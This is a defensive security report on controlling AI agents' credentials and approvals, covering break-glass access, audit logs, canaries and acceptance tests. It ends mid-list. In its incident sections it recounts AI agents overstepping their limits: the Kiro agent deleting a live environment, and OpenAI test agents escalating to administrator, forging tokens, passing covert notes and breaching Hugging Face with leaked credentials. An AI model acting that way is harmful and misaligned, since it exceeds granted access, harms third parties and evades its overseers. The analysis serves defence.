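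If a key requires only a touch, a tap doesn't prove who authorized the action, because anyone holding Omar's key can touch it. IBM's announcement goes too far for such keys when it says that a tap proves a specific person authorized the action. A key or passkey that also requires a PIN or fingerprint gives much better evidence of who responded. Hartman lists theft of the key as a remaining risk.

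Neither method proves that the approver understood the request. The 910 testers who approved the dangerous command in Anthropic's study were all present, so passkeys would have produced 910 valid signatures for a command that nobody should have approved. A tap may slow people down a little, but after fifty requests it may become as automatic as a click.

### Emergency access

Emergency access is a documented way to skip normal approval in an urgent case, with its own limits and a later review. Hartman calls it "break-glass" and specifies five things. Two people must authorize it, it skips the broker's policy check, it leaves an audit record, it ends after 30 minutes by default, and a review must follow. A company could turn that into this procedure:

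1. The on-call engineer declares an emergency and names the incident, the system and the access needed.
2. Two people from an emergency list authorize it with their own security keys. The engineer doesn't count as one of them.
3. The broker writes the audit record and alerts the security team.
4. The delivery service checks both signatures and issues the credential to the engineer, not the agent.
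5. The engineer makes the repair and records each change.
6. After 30 minutes, the broker stops issuing credentials and revokes any that still work.
7. The next working day, people who took no part review the changes. They reverse any that aren't needed, and two approvers must agree to the rest.

Step 2 is stricter than Hartman's draft, which doesn't say whether the requester can be one of the two. Step 4 also goes beyond the draft by giving the credential to a person. At 2:10 a.m., the evidence of an emergency may come largely from the agent, and a planted instruction may have shaped what it reports.

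The signature check in step 4 fills a gap in the draft. The delivery service normally requires the decision service's signature, but the emergency route bypasses the decision service.

The 30-minute limit doesn't automatically apply to credentials from other platforms. If the broker issues a GitHub installation token in the 29th minute, the token works for another hour unless someone revokes it. An AWS session that starts in the same minute lasts until at least the 44th. A database account that the engineer creates has no time limit, so the review has to look for changes that outlast the emergency.

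Hartman's emergency route skips the policy check but still requires a second person, so if the normal process is stuck because Omar is asleep, someone else has to be available. Adding people to the emergency list solves this better than requiring fewer approvals. Under the earlier assumptions, getting approval from any two of five people would take 4.5 minutes, provided the company ensures that they aren't all asleep or in the same meeting.

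The company can also prepare repairs that don't need emergency access. For example, Ruth and Omar could pre-approve a switch back to the service's old database account, which already has the right permissions. One engineer could then make the switch at night.

### When the broker or approval service is down

Hartman's draft states what happens when each part of the broker fails. With the lifetimes chosen earlier, the effects on the maintenance agent would be:

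| What is down | What continues | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Approval service | Log reads and the two automatic restarts | The third restart and all privilege changes |
| Identity service | Sessions that already have an identity document, for up to an hour | New sessions |
| Decision service, delivery service, vault or audit log | Calls with tokens already issued, for up to 15 minutes for logs and 2 minutes for restarts | All new tokens |

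This division makes sense for the approval service because the automatic actions never depended on it. After an outage, the service should recheck waiting requests before completing them, because earlier approvals may be out of date.

The emergency route will fail in some outages. It bypasses only the decision service, so it still needs the delivery service and the vault to supply a credential. Hartman's rule is to issue no credentials if the audit log is down, and the draft makes no exception for emergencies. The draft also doesn't describe how two people would authorize emergency access while the approval service is down.

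The company therefore needs a last resort that doesn't depend on the broker. It could keep one administrator credential offline for each critical system, with two people each holding something needed to unlock it. Any use should trigger an alert from the target system itself, and the company should replace the credential afterwards. The company should keep no more than one per critical system, because these credentials are standing privilege, which the rest of the design tries to remove.

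An attacker may cause an outage on purpose. If the maintenance agent's request for payroll access would fail the policy check, the attacker can flood the decision service until it stops responding, then count on staff to declare an emergency. Two people must still approve the request, but they do so in a hurry and without the automated check. The company can enforce a few absolute limits in the delivery service, such as never issuing payroll credentials for an ordering incident, so that they apply during emergencies too.

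A deadline can have the same effect without an attacker. Hartman lists organizational pressure as a separate threat because it leads people to create undocumented ways around the broker. Convenient bypasses can become routine. For example, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Users can choose that mode without anyone else's agreement, so the figure doesn't predict how often a company would misuse an emergency route that requires two people.

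The risk grows if the emergency route is much faster than the normal one. If ordinary changes need two named approvers and emergencies need any two of five, an engineer can save more than ten minutes by calling a deadline an emergency. The mandatory review discourages this only if somebody holds it every time. If the real problem in most of the reviewed cases was a missing approver, the company should add approvers to the normal route.

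## Incidents in which credentials or approvals failed

An approval rule that people can skip under pressure may also fail to cover an agent at all, as appears to have happened at AWS in December 2025. In March 2026, a compromised version of the LiteLLM software stole stored credentials. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing used a shared credential to gain administrator rights, and agents later broke into another company. The published accounts describe what happened, but any judgement about which control would have changed the outcome is an inference.

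### The Kiro agent at AWS

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes there, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers went ahead without it. The newspaper also reported another outage involving one of Amazon's AI tools.

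Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It called the event extremely limited, because it affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions and no customers had asked about it. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Neither side has published logs that would settle that disagreement.

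The two accounts of the December event conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests, because a role can have too many permissions and an agent can then use them badly. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with that role. This is true of the permissions, but it doesn't explain what happened to the second approval. If the Financial Times is right, engineers normally got a second approval, and the role let Kiro make the change without one.

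A short-lived credential would probably have made no difference, because deleting an environment takes only one request with a valid credential. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped Kiro. A system that blocked the deletion until a second person approved it would also have worked, provided that person could see that the request would delete a live environment. Amazon did not say when its staff noticed the problem.

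Amazon says its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access". That could mean that a colleague reviews each change, or only that a colleague agrees before an engineer gets access. In the second case, an agent could delete the environment hours later with no further review. Amazon also did not say whether the engineer running an agent counts as one of the reviewers.

### The LiteLLM theft

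The LiteLLM theft is the motivating example for Hartman's broker design. The compromised package of LiteLLM, a gateway to AI providers, stole credentials stored on the machines that ran it. The number of victims and how long the theft went unnoticed are less certain than the kind of theft, so the case is weak evidence about scale.

A program normally gives each package it loads the same access as its own code. If a gateway can read twenty providers' keys, a malicious package it loads can read them too, so the malicious code didn't need to gain authority step by step.

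Where the AI providers issued short-lived tokens, expiry would have helped only after a company had removed the bad package, because until then the package could have stolen each new token.

An approval rule would have been harder to apply. Updating the gateway's software is a privilege change, because it alters code that runs with access to every key. Two approvers who see only a new version number will probably approve it, and few people could find malicious code hidden in thousands of lines that someone else wrote. A company might do better to install only versions that have been public for a week or two, and to require two approvals for exceptions such as urgent security fixes. It could also let the gateway connect only to its AI providers, which would make it harder for malicious code to send the keys out.

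### How agents at OpenAI became administrators

OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, have published far more about their incident. The agents worked in isolated containers, most of which had little or no internet access. Some were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Dubach (2026) rightly points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one unusual test like this can't show how often agents will behave this way.

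The agents got software through OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. According to OpenAI's August technical report, many containers used the same credential for this service by design. In May, agents that couldn't get files they needed began leaving notes in the package service that other agents found. They didn't have to exploit a flaw to do this because the shared credential let them write to the service, even though OpenAI's timeline describes it as a "reader" credential.

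The shared credential could also obtain a refresh token, and on 26 June agents found a flaw in how the service renewed tokens. Through it, they obtained an administrator token. Their authority then grew quickly:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents obtain an administrator token |
| 26 June, 20:28 and 20:37 | They create two accounts with administrator rights |
| 26 June, 23:01 | They download an add-on that can run commands |
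| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious network activity |
| 29 June, 04:55 | Agents run the add-on for the first time that OpenAI could confirm |
| 4 July, late | Heavy use by the agents makes the service unavailable |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident while restoring the service |

The agents created the first new account thirteen minutes after they obtained the administrator token. A ten-minute token would have expired by then, but the agents could probably have used the same flaw to get another. Once they had created the accounts, they no longer needed the token. Giving the containers a credential that couldn't obtain refresh tokens would have been a more useful restriction, since the containers didn't need refresh tokens to fetch packages.

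Two-party approval for new administrators and add-ons might also have helped on the first evening, because the agents' token alone would not have been enough to add them. But the flaw had already made the service treat an ordinary caller as an administrator, and another flaw might have bypassed the approval check. After 29 June, the agents could run commands as the service itself, so only a rule enforced by a separate system would have had much chance of stopping them.

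On 27 June, responders correctly linked the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, almost nine days after the administrator token. Later that day, it took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

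OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new containers and blocked the flawed renewal function. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service. The revocation had ended their old access, but they had found a different flaw that didn't require that access.

Removing the shared credential also didn't ensure that each agent had its own identity, because the rebuilt service still accepted some anonymous callers. On 9 July it issued anonymous access tokens that lasted a year, although a container running a single test has no obvious need for such a long-lived token. Later attempts to gain administrator rights failed.

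OpenAI hasn't said who approved restarting the tests on 7 July. Requiring two people to approve it would have been sensible, because the restart also restored the agents' access to the package service. But a second approver might not have changed the decision. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the agents' message exchange was, so two of them could have made the same mistake.

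### From leaked tokens to Hugging Face's production systems

The agents worked out that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them where other agents could find them. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had used six other exposed Hugging Face tokens.

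Short lifetimes would probably have helped most at this point. OpenAI did not say how long the 14 credentials had been public, but if they had expired after a day, an agent searching public datasets would have been much less likely to find one that worked. However, the credentials gave the agents only the access of ordinary users, which they might have gained anyway by opening an account of their own.

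On 11 July at 04:38 UTC, a malicious dataset caused one of Hugging Face's production programs to disclose its credentials. By 05:04, agents had posted credentials for Hugging Face and its cloud storage on their message board. If those credentials had lasted only 15 minutes, they would have expired before another agent could read them. But agents in other test runs triggered the same disclosure themselves, so they could have obtained new credentials.

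By 16:07, agents were running their own commands on a production machine. Hugging Face's forensic timeline, as described in trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), traces how they gained further authority, mostly by using credentials and permissions as the system allowed:

1. They obtained the identity of the server on which the compromised program was running.
2. With that identity, they requested tokens belonging to other services in the same cluster, a group of servers managed together. The cluster issued tokens valid for 24 hours.
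3. One of these services handled storage but also had permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster. Agents used that permission to take full control of a server, then spread to eleven servers.
4. They read the cluster's stored secrets, including one entry that contained 136 keys.
5. One credential from that entry belonged to an internal connector that several clusters shared, and it gave the agents full administrator rights.

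According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents used the connector's credential at 22:43, about six and a half hours after the first command. The 24-hour tokens lasted much longer than the agents needed. Even five-minute tokens might not have stopped them, because they could request more as long as they had the server's identity.

The accounts differ slightly on how much access the agents gained. Hugging Face's timeline describes full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes equivalent rights on one cluster and the ability to start a highly privileged program in another. Both accounts support the view that the agents could not have used this route if the storage service had been unable to start programs anywhere and the connector had lacked administrator rights.

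noze attributes the connector's administrator rights to a provisioning error years earlier. A second reviewer might have caught that error when someone first set up the connector. By July, requiring approval for privilege changes would not have helped at this step, because the connector already had the rights and the agents only had to use them.

Narrow permissions blocked some of the agents' requests. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but the cluster denied its requests for broader lists and stored secrets. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls also denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents got past these limits by finding other identities with more access, so a company has to check every identity an agent might reach, not just the one it starts with.

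According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents also found a private key for Hugging Face's code repository at 19:32 on 11 July and downloaded source code more than 29 hours later. The key still worked, whereas a one-hour repository token stolen at 19:32 would have expired long before the download.

On 13 July, agents changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request and caused the automated tests to send a signal over the network. Someone closed the request, and nothing from it reached production. trackr.live credits a policy that blocked harmful changes to the build scripts at execution. Requiring approval only before a merge would not have prevented the signal, because the tests ran earlier. If the maintenance agent's company automatically tests proposed policy changes, the code could run before Ruth or Omar has read it, so the tests shouldn't have access to production credentials or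 the deployment system.

### Forged identity tokens

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had harvested cloud and cluster credentials but didn't mention a signing key. The company's forensic timeline, published on 27 July, does mention one. With the stolen key, the agent "minted its own short-lived, correctly-signed identity tokens", according to the passage that trackr.live quotes.

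OpenAI reports that on 12 July an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The two companies had different records of the incident, but both report that the token was forged.

The tokens were short-lived, but this gave little protection because the agents could forge another whenever they needed one. As with a stolen broker key, the issuer's log had no record of the forged tokens. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face established only that the tokens worked on the services the agents targeted. Other services might have rejected them, because a service can reject a correctly signed token if it names the wrong recipient or a user without permission.

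Hugging Face replaced the key, but forged tokens may still have worked for a while, because services often store a list of the keys they trust. A service with an old copy of the list would accept a forged token until it refreshed the list or the token expired. trackr.live therefore recommends recording how long each service keeps its copy, which a company needs to know to determine when a stolen key has stopped working everywhere.

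trackr.live proposes preventing the theft by keeping the key in a service that signs tokens but never releases the key. Agents that controlled the program requesting signatures could still have used the key, as they could with secure hardware. To limit this, a separate signing program would have to check each token's user, recipient and lifetime before signing it. The agents could then have forged only tokens that passed these checks.

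On 13 July, agents stole the signing key of OpenAI's own package service and created an administrator token. They left the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens in a part of the service that anyone could read. Six days later, agents running on a different model found this material and created a new administrator token without having to repeat the theft. Cancelling the earlier token would not have stopped them.

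### Detection at the two companies

The intrusion into Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the company cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. Several security tools had produced signals. According to trackr.live, the system connected them but didn't treat them as urgent or alert the on-call team.

OpenAI took longer to recognize its part in the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the first disclosure, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving the package service's identities. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. The revocations began the same day, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

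Less than three hours after the alert, and before the order to stop, agents had obtained credentials and used them to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret storage. The incident shows why revocation can't depend on a long investigation while an agent is still active.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored on another company's service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. This helped OpenAI connect the two investigations, a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

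### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

OpenAI had blocked its research containers from using the package service on 20 July, and it later removed the service from them entirely. Section IX of its report sets out the longer-term plan. It concentrates on isolation, monitoring and the speed of response:

| Subject | What section IX promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Tighter limits, including controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries | Who approves exceptions, which OpenAI will consider case by case |
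| Credentials | Monitoring of identity and access activity | Maximum lifetimes, a separate credential for each agent and protection for signing keys |
| Stopping agents | Round-the-clock alerts, and tools to halt tests by workload, agent or task | How soon staff must revoke the agents' credentials |
| Approvals | Clearer rules on who approves restoring systems after an incident | Whether two people must agree to that or to any privilege change |

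OpenAI's promise on network boundaries comes closest to a control on privilege changes. OpenAI intends to prevent the workloads from changing those boundaries at all. This suits the case better than an approval prompt, because a test container has no good reason to widen its own network access and the agents in the incident had shown they would look for a way around a refusal.

In June, OpenAI's on-call team let a suspicious test continue. Under the new plan, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds. It claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

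The plan's lack of commitments on credentials is harder to justify. The shared credential helped the agents become administrators in June, and a stolen signing key let them return in July. Removing the package service prevents agents from using those same routes again, and OpenAI may have changed how it handles shared credentials and signing keys without announcing it. But the plan has no general rule to stop another internal service from issuing one credential to hundreds of agents.

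Outside reviewers haven't filled this gap. Redwood Research, which assessed the agents' behavior without payment from OpenAI, did not review the company's planned remedies.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on which programs its clusters will run and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day. According to noze, it blocked programs from obtaining the identity of the server they run on, which was the agents' first step in gaining further access. This is probably the most direct of the published fixes, because the later requests for tokens depended on that identity.

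Hugging Face was also more explicit about credential lifetimes. In excerpts reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it names long-lived credentials as one of the weaknesses the agents used and lists short-lived credentials among its priorities, alongside strict isolation and narrower trust between systems. That weighting is fair, given how easily the agents obtained new tokens.

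### Where each control would have mattered

The three incidents involved several different failures, and no single control would have prevented all of them. These are inferences from the published accounts:

| Failure | Shorter lifetimes | Narrower scope or isolation | Two-party approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro deleted a live AWS environment | No help | A role that couldn't delete it would have worked | Would have paused the deletion if AWS's systems had enforced it |
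| A LiteLLM package stole stored keys | Would have helped with keys used later | Limits on outgoing connections might have helped | Little help, because reviewers would probably have missed the malicious code |
| Agents became administrators of OpenAI's package service | Little help, because they could renew their access | A credential without refresh tokens would have blocked the route they used | Might have helped if a separate system enforced it |
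| Agents used leaked Hugging Face user credentials | Would probably have helped most | Little help, because they needed only ordinary user access | No help |
| Agents became administrators at Hugging Face | Little help | Fewer rights for the storage service and connector would have blocked the route they used | Might have caught the connector's excessive rights when someone granted them |
| Agents forged Hugging Face identity tokens | No help | Keeping the signing key out of reach would have prevented its theft | No help after the theft |

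Expiry would have mattered most for the leaked user credentials. Once the agents were inside a cluster that would issue them new tokens, the scope of those tokens mattered more than their expiry.

OpenAI, like AWS, had a safeguard that did not constrain its agents. The agents in the ExploitGym tests ran without the automated reviewer that OpenAI provides for Codex. After the incident, OpenAI tried the reviewer on records of several of those runs. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

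OpenAI wanted to measure the models' abilities without its usual safeguards, so it had a reason to remove checks on how they attacked the test targets, but that reason doesn't apply to connections outside the test. A reviewer that examined only those outside connections could have left the measurement unaffected and still stopped an agent from using someone else's credentials.

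## Testing whether the controls hold

OpenAI described its shared package-service credential as a "reader" credential, but agents could write with it. An assessor therefore can't rely on labels and diagrams. They need a list of what the agent can actually reach, and then have to try the calls that should fail.

### Listing every credential the agent can reach

The inventory should start from the agent's running process, because the company's register lists only the credentials somebody remembered to record. The assessor opens a session under the agent's account and searches every file the account can read, the agent's environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), and the configuration of each connected tool. They also check whether the process can obtain the identity of the server it runs on, as the agents did at Hugging Face. Then they ask the administrators of each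 target system which accounts and keys exist and who owns them.

For the maintenance agent, the result might look like this:

| Credential | Where it is | Scope | Lifetime | Owner | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Agent's memory | Requests to the broker | 1 hour | Platform team | New attestation |
| Log-reading token | Agent's memory | One service's logs | 15 minutes | Omar | New request |
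| Restart token | Agent's memory | One service | 2 minutes | Omar | New request |
| Policy-change token | Agent's memory | One approved change | 10 minutes | Ruth | Two new approvals |
| Chat token | Chat tool's configuration | Every company channel | No expiry | Nobody | None |
| Database password | Old configuration file | Full control of the orders database | No expiry | An engineer who has left | None |

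The database password is the most serious finding. While it works, the agent can change the access policy without Ruth, Omar or the broker.

A credential can also allow more than its written scope states. If a service's logs contain a password, a token that can read those logs gives access to whatever the password opens. Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* summarizes advice from Roy Katmor, chief executive of Orchid, who recommends recording an agent's owner, tools, credentials, effective authority and behavior. In his example, an onboarding agent is connected to payroll and other systems, and its account gradually gains authority well beyond the agent's original job.

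The inventory also has to cover agents that nobody registered. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The assessor can test this by starting an unregistered copy of the agent and having it request a token.

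If several agents share a key, the company has a more basic problem. AWS puts shared keys at the lowest level of its maturity scale for agent credentials, along with unreviewed permissions and logs that don't clearly separate agents' actions from people's.

### Acceptance tests

The company should run these tests only on its own systems and accounts, preferably with a copy of the orders database filled with invented customers. The owners of those systems should know when the tests will happen.

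The assessor should send the forbidden calls directly, using the agent's credentials, rather than ask the model to attempt them, because if the model refuses, the database's own checks remain untested. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

Each test needs a valid call first. If a log-reading token never worked because of a typing mistake, its refusal after expiry proves nothing.

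| Test | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Use a log-reading token 20 minutes after issue | The log store refuses it | The log store doesn't check expiry, or its clock is wrong |
| Copy a restart token, without its private key, to another machine and use it | The service refuses it | A thief can use a copied token until it expires |
| Revoke the agent's access, then use its current token and request a new one | Both calls fail within the agreed time | The service doesn't learn of revocations, or the broker still trusts the agent |
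| Call the orders database directly from the agent's machine | The network blocks the call, or the database refuses it | The agent can avoid the broker's limits and its log |
| Have Ruth request a policy change, then approve it from her second account | The approval service doesn't count her approval | One person can supply an approval for their own request |
| Add another account to a policy change after both approvals | The database refuses the write | The approvals cover a request number and not its content |
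| Remove Omar from the approver list after he approves, then apply the change | The database refuses the write until another approver agrees | The system doesn't check whether approvers still have authority |
| Stop the log service, then request a token | The broker issues nothing | An attacker can stop the log and then work without leaving a record |

Some failures can't be fixed quickly. For example, a service that accepts only bearer tokens will fail the copied-token test unless the company puts a proxy in front of it.

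Before the test, the company has to agree on how soon after revocation an agent must lose access. AWS sets the goal of cutting off unauthorized access "within minutes" of revoking an agent's identity. A log store that never checks for revocation can't meet a five-minute limit with fifteen-minute tokens, however quickly staff respond, because it accepts each token until it expires.

The edited change tests whether each approval is tied to one exact action, a property that newer proposals state explicitly. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, creates this tie cryptographically and has approvers hold their own signing keys. Those keys suggest another test, in which an administrator of the approval service tries to create an approval in Ruth's name without her key.

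The log test should also cover a log service that accepts connections but stores nothing, as may happen when its disk is full. A broker that only checks whether the service responds would keep issuing tokens.

Passing a test once doesn't prove that every server behaves the same way. Suppose one of ten log servers has an old configuration and ignores expiry. A single call to a random server misses the fault 90% of the time, and 20 such calls all miss it 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Sending one call to each server finds it.

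A sound design can also fail once installed. Louck and colleagues judged CORAL's architecture robust but found authentication and authorization failures at the working server's gateway. The company should therefore repeat the tests after software updates. In the Help Net Security interview, Thakker recommends automated tests whenever someone adds a tool or connector, because these additions change the agent's exposure. His tests include having the agent try to read its own credentials, contact an address outside its permitted list and edit its own configuration.

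### What official guidance requires

CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the six agencies' guidance on 1 May. Many of its recommendations are too general to pass or fail, such as improving staff knowledge of AI. Others translate directly into tests:

| Recommendation from the six agencies | Test for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Give agents no write access to logs | Use the agent's credentials to add, edit and delete an audit entry |
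| Hold requests to delete logs until a human approves them | File a request and confirm that the log stays intact |
| Prevent agents from changing their own privileges | Use the agent's token to raise its restart limit |
| Use just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions | Confirm that no policy-change token exists before the approvals |
| Let designers or operators decide when an action needs approval | Have the agent label a policy change "routine" and confirm that it still needs approval |

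The guidance illustrates the risk to logs with an invented case. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs.

For high-stakes actions, the six agencies recommend human approval and agreement among several AI agents. This is weaker than two-party approval, because one person and a group of models could satisfy it. NIST's dual authorization control is a better standard for changes to the orders database's policy because it requires two people.

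The Open Web Application Security Project's list of the top ten risks for agents (OWASP, 2025) includes identity and privilege abuse, and notes that leaked credentials have let agents act far beyond their intended scope. The list helps with choosing tests but doesn't define what counts as passing. For pass criteria, testers can use OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, which groups 191 requirements into three levels of assurance. It recommends that most production systems aim for at least the second level.

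One of those requirements, C9.4.3, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can check this easily, but a company that replaces a key once a year would pass. The standard's chapter on agents also covers human approval for high-impact actions, runtime authorization and emergency stop mechanisms, according to LRQA, an assurance company. The assessor still has to supply the company's own limits, such as one hour for the identity document.

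NIST has not yet set comparable requirements for agents' identities. Smith (2026), in *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*, describes a February paper that asked for public comment. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, the paper's scope includes logging agents' actions and attributing them, and comments closed on 2 April. Because the paper is a consultation, a supplier's claim to comply with it does not show that the supplier's controls meet any NIST requirement.

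### Linking a request to its effect

After a policy change, an investigator should be able to start with the new line in the policy and find who approved it. That requires shared identifiers in the records of several systems. For the change that Ruth and Omar approved, the records could be:

```
02:20:04  REQUEST   request=r-881  agent=maintenance-agent/session-0210
                    target=orders-database/access-policy  content=9f2c...
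02:25:10  APPROVAL  request=r-881  approval=ap-0412  approver=ruth  content=9f2c...
02:40:02  APPROVAL  request=r-881  approval=ap-0412  approver=omar  content=9f2c...
02:40:58  ISSUED    request=r-881  approval=ap-0412  token=t-5530  expires=02:50:58
02:41:07  EFFECT    token=t-5530   version=7 to 8    added=orders-app-2
```

The request number connects the first four records, and the token's identifier connects the fourth to the fifth. The content digest lets the investigator confirm that both people approved the same text. The records never contain the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use the token.

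The database has to write the last record, because the broker can record that it issued a token but not what changed in the database. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends logging outcomes as well as actions.

Hartman's sample audit entry includes an identifier that links related events, but the entry has room for only one approver, so a two-party approval needs two entries or a longer field. The entry also has no identifier for the issued token, which makes it hard to match with the database's log.

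The agent must not be able to alter any of these records. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacked it could make an unauthorized change and delete the evidence, or forge a record of Omar's approval. The agent can keep its own working notes, but the broker, approval service and database should write their audit entries directly to a separate log service.

Hartman also calls for hash chaining, which makes later edits detectable. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own text and the previous entry's hash:

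```
hash(n) = H( hash(n−1) + entry(n) )
```

H is a cryptographic hash function, and the plus sign joins the two pieces of data. If someone deletes Omar's approval, the next entry's hash no longer matches.

An attacker with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or remove the newest entries, and the chain would still pass verification. To detect this, the log service can send its latest hash to a separately administered system every minute. The attacker could then hide changes only to entries newer than the last saved hash. The assessor should edit one entry in a copy of the log and confirm that verification fails. Hartman's draft places this verification in its most advanced tier, so a basic broker may not include it.

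### Comparing the two logs

If the company loads the orders database's log and the broker's log into one place, a short query can find calls that went around the broker:

```sql
SELECT t.time, t.login, t.action
FROM target_log t
LEFT JOIN broker_issued b
  ON  t.token_id = b.token_id
  AND t.time BETWEEN b.issued_at AND b.expires_at
WHERE b.token_id IS NULL;
```

The query takes every call the orders database received and looks for a token that the broker had issued and that hadn't expired. It returns the calls for which it finds none. The results might lead to these conclusions:

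| Call in the database's log | Broker's record | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 02:41, adds orders-app-2 with token t-5530 | Issued at 02:40 for this change | The records match, so the query doesn't return the call |
| 03:12, reads the orders table with a password | None | Somebody used a credential from outside the broker |
| 03:20, edits the policy with token t-5530 | Expired at 02:50 | The database accepted an expired token |

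The same comparison could reveal forged tokens like those in the Hugging Face incident.

The results can also include legitimate calls. For example, the ordering service has its own database account, so the company needs a list of accounts that don't use the broker. The query should allow for small clock differences and wait for delayed log entries before raising an alarm.

If a thief uses a stolen token before it expires, the calls will match the broker's record. Comparing the caller's network address with the agent's may reveal the theft, but not if the thief works from the agent's machine. Calls that a hijacked agent makes with its own tokens will match completely.

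Proxies require a different comparison because, as Thakker warns in the Help Net Security interview, agents that share one credential behind a proxy all look the same in the logs. The company can still compare the number of calls the proxy forwarded to the database with the number the database received with the proxy's credential. If the totals for an hour are 412 and 415, three calls need an explanation. Giving each forwarded call an identifier that both systems record would show which three.

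### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a planted fake that no legitimate task uses, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Hartman includes canaries in even the most basic broker and would end the agent's session as soon as the agent accesses one.

For the maintenance agent, the company could set one up this way:

1. Create a database account with a plausible name, such as orders-backup, and give it no permissions.
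2. Put its password in an old-looking configuration file that the agent can read.
3. Set the orders database to raise an alarm at any login attempt with that name.
4. Record which file contains it, and use a different account for each hiding place.
5. Try the password once a month, and measure how long the alarm takes to reach someone.

The database should raise the alarm because an intruder may copy the password and try it from another machine. Hartman likewise recommends detection at both the target service and the vault. If each file contains a separate canary, responders can tell from the account name which file the intruder read.

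Canary credentials are well suited to detecting agents that try whatever credentials they find. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent collected and tested 14 leaked user credentials, and a canary among them could have triggered an alarm. When a canary is triggered, responders should cut off the agent's access, whether an attacker hijacked the agent or it overstepped on its own.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An attacker who uses only the agent's normal permissions has no reason to use a canary credential, and one who knows where the canaries are can avoid them. Security tools that test every password they find can also cause false alarms, so the people who run them need a list of the canaries, which must be stored where the agent can't access it.

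### Rehearsing a quiet attack

The acceptance tests check each control separately. A rehearsal shows whether staff can find and stop an agent whose actions the controls allow. Thakker would assume that a prompt injection will eventually work, then measure how far the hijacked agent gets, which controls hold and how long people take to notice.

He warns against rehearsing only dramatic incidents. In the costliest one he has seen this year, agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud services in 36 hours, which eventually showed up on the bill. But a hijacked agent is more likely to read the data it normally reads and leak it slowly.

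For the maintenance agent, the exercise could start with a complaint from a customer whose address has leaked. The organizer then reveals an odd pattern in the agent's chat messages and, later, the planted instruction in the error log. At each stage, staff decide what to do using only the evidence they have so far. They have to identify which of the agent's twenty copies is affected, stop it without stopping overnight maintenance, and determine who has the authority to do so.

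### Measuring the controls each month

Four measures can show whether the controls keep working between tests:

```
Two-approver share  =  privilege changes with two distinct approvers,
                       neither of them the requester
                       ÷ all privilege changes in the target systems' logs

Revocation time     =  time when the last service refuses the agent's access
                       − time of the alarm

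Standing share      =  hours of access that no task needed
                       ÷ all hours of access

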